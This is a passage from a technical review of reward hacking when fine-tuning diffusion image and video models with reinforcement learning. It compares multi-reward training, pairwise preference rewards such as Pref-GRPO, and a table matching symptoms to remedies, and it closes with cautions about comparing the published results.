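| CLIP | 0.225 | 0.343 | 0.290 | 0.280 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.173 | 0.391 | 0.344 | 0.314 |
| GenEval | 0.156 | 0.639 | 0.499 | 0.424 |

Separate heads helped on every reward, but joint training still achieved only 71% of the GenEval gain and 55% of the CLIP gain that came from training on each reward alone. Conflicts between rewards are one possible explanation. Another is less training on each task, since the joint runs drew only a third of their prompts from each task's dataset.

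He and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they trained on a reward mixture of 80% OCR, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward. OCR accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO, even though they trained on the mixture without a KL penalty. GARDO uses the same two extra scorers only to choose which images to penalise, so the model doesn't have to raise its scores on them.

A weighted sum of rewards can also rise while one of its components falls. One of Ye and colleagues' video rewards averaged visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the text. DanceGRPO achieved the highest average, but its text-agreement score fell by 16% for text-to-video and 28% for image-to-video. Plotting each component separately would reveal such a drop.

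Several rewards can share a weakness, as HPS and Grounding DINO did with broken limbs in Hong and colleagues' runs. Liang and colleagues report that using multiple rewards reduced and delayed hacking, but that long enough training still brought it back. They recommend early stopping even with multiple rewards.

### Comparing images in pairs

Pref-GRPO, a 2025 method by Yibin Wang and others, replaces absolute scores with comparisons. A preference model compares pairs of images generated for the same prompt, and each image's reward is the fraction of its comparisons it wins. Tiny differences between scores therefore no longer directly affect the advantages.

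How much this helps depends on the judge. If the judge prefers the same irrelevant detail every time, it ranks the group clearly from best to worst, however small the real differences are. If it chooses at random between equally good images, the win rates stay near 50%, but dividing by their standard deviation would magnify the random differences again.

He et al. object that the method works only with preference rewards and takes a lot of computation. Comparing all pairs in a group of 24 requires 276 judgements, while an ordinary scorer needs 24. Their objections don't concern the method's results, which they didn't test against GARDO's.

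### Matching the remedy to the symptom

The symptoms suggest where to start:

| Symptom | First remedy to try | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Good pictures, but the penalty makes learning too slow | GARDO's gate, or a penalty that grows with the reward | Whether the new exploits also fool the other scorers |
| The pretrained model almost never succeeds at the task | A moving reference with a weak fixed penalty | Total distance from the pretrained model |
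| Noise or damaged textures while the KL looks stable | DDRL's denoising loss on real or generated images | Whether the denoising loss still rises |
| Images for the same prompt grow alike | GARDO's nearest-neighbour term, or DDRL | Variety and quality together |
| Nearly equal images get large advantages | No division by the standard deviation | Progress on difficult prompts |
| Ratios almost never reach the upper clipping limit | GRPO-Guard | Held-out scores at equal reward |
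| Correct objects on blank backgrounds | A preference model as a second reward | Each reward separately |
| Broken limbs or merged objects | ArtifactReward | New kinds of artefact |

It makes sense to start with changes that take little effort, such as leaving out the standard deviation, and to add one remedy at a time. Several published methods combine three or more changes, so copying a whole method may add complexity with no benefit.

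The published numbers are not enough to rank these methods. Nearly all the numbers come from the people who proposed the method, who had more reason to tune their own runs than the baselines, although Ye and colleagues used over 15% of their computation to tune the baselines. Baseline scores also differ between papers. The pretrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, has an ImageReward score of 0.83 in He and colleagues' paper and 1.13 in Ye and colleagues'.

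Most of the evidence on quality also comes from reward models, which can miss the faults a remedy is meant to prevent. The largest exception is the set of human votes from Ye and colleagues. *GRPO-Guard* also reports human judgements of 100 image pairs per task, which favoured its method on quality. Anyone adopting one of these remedies should compare it with a tuned fixed penalty at equal proxy reward, using blind human votes.
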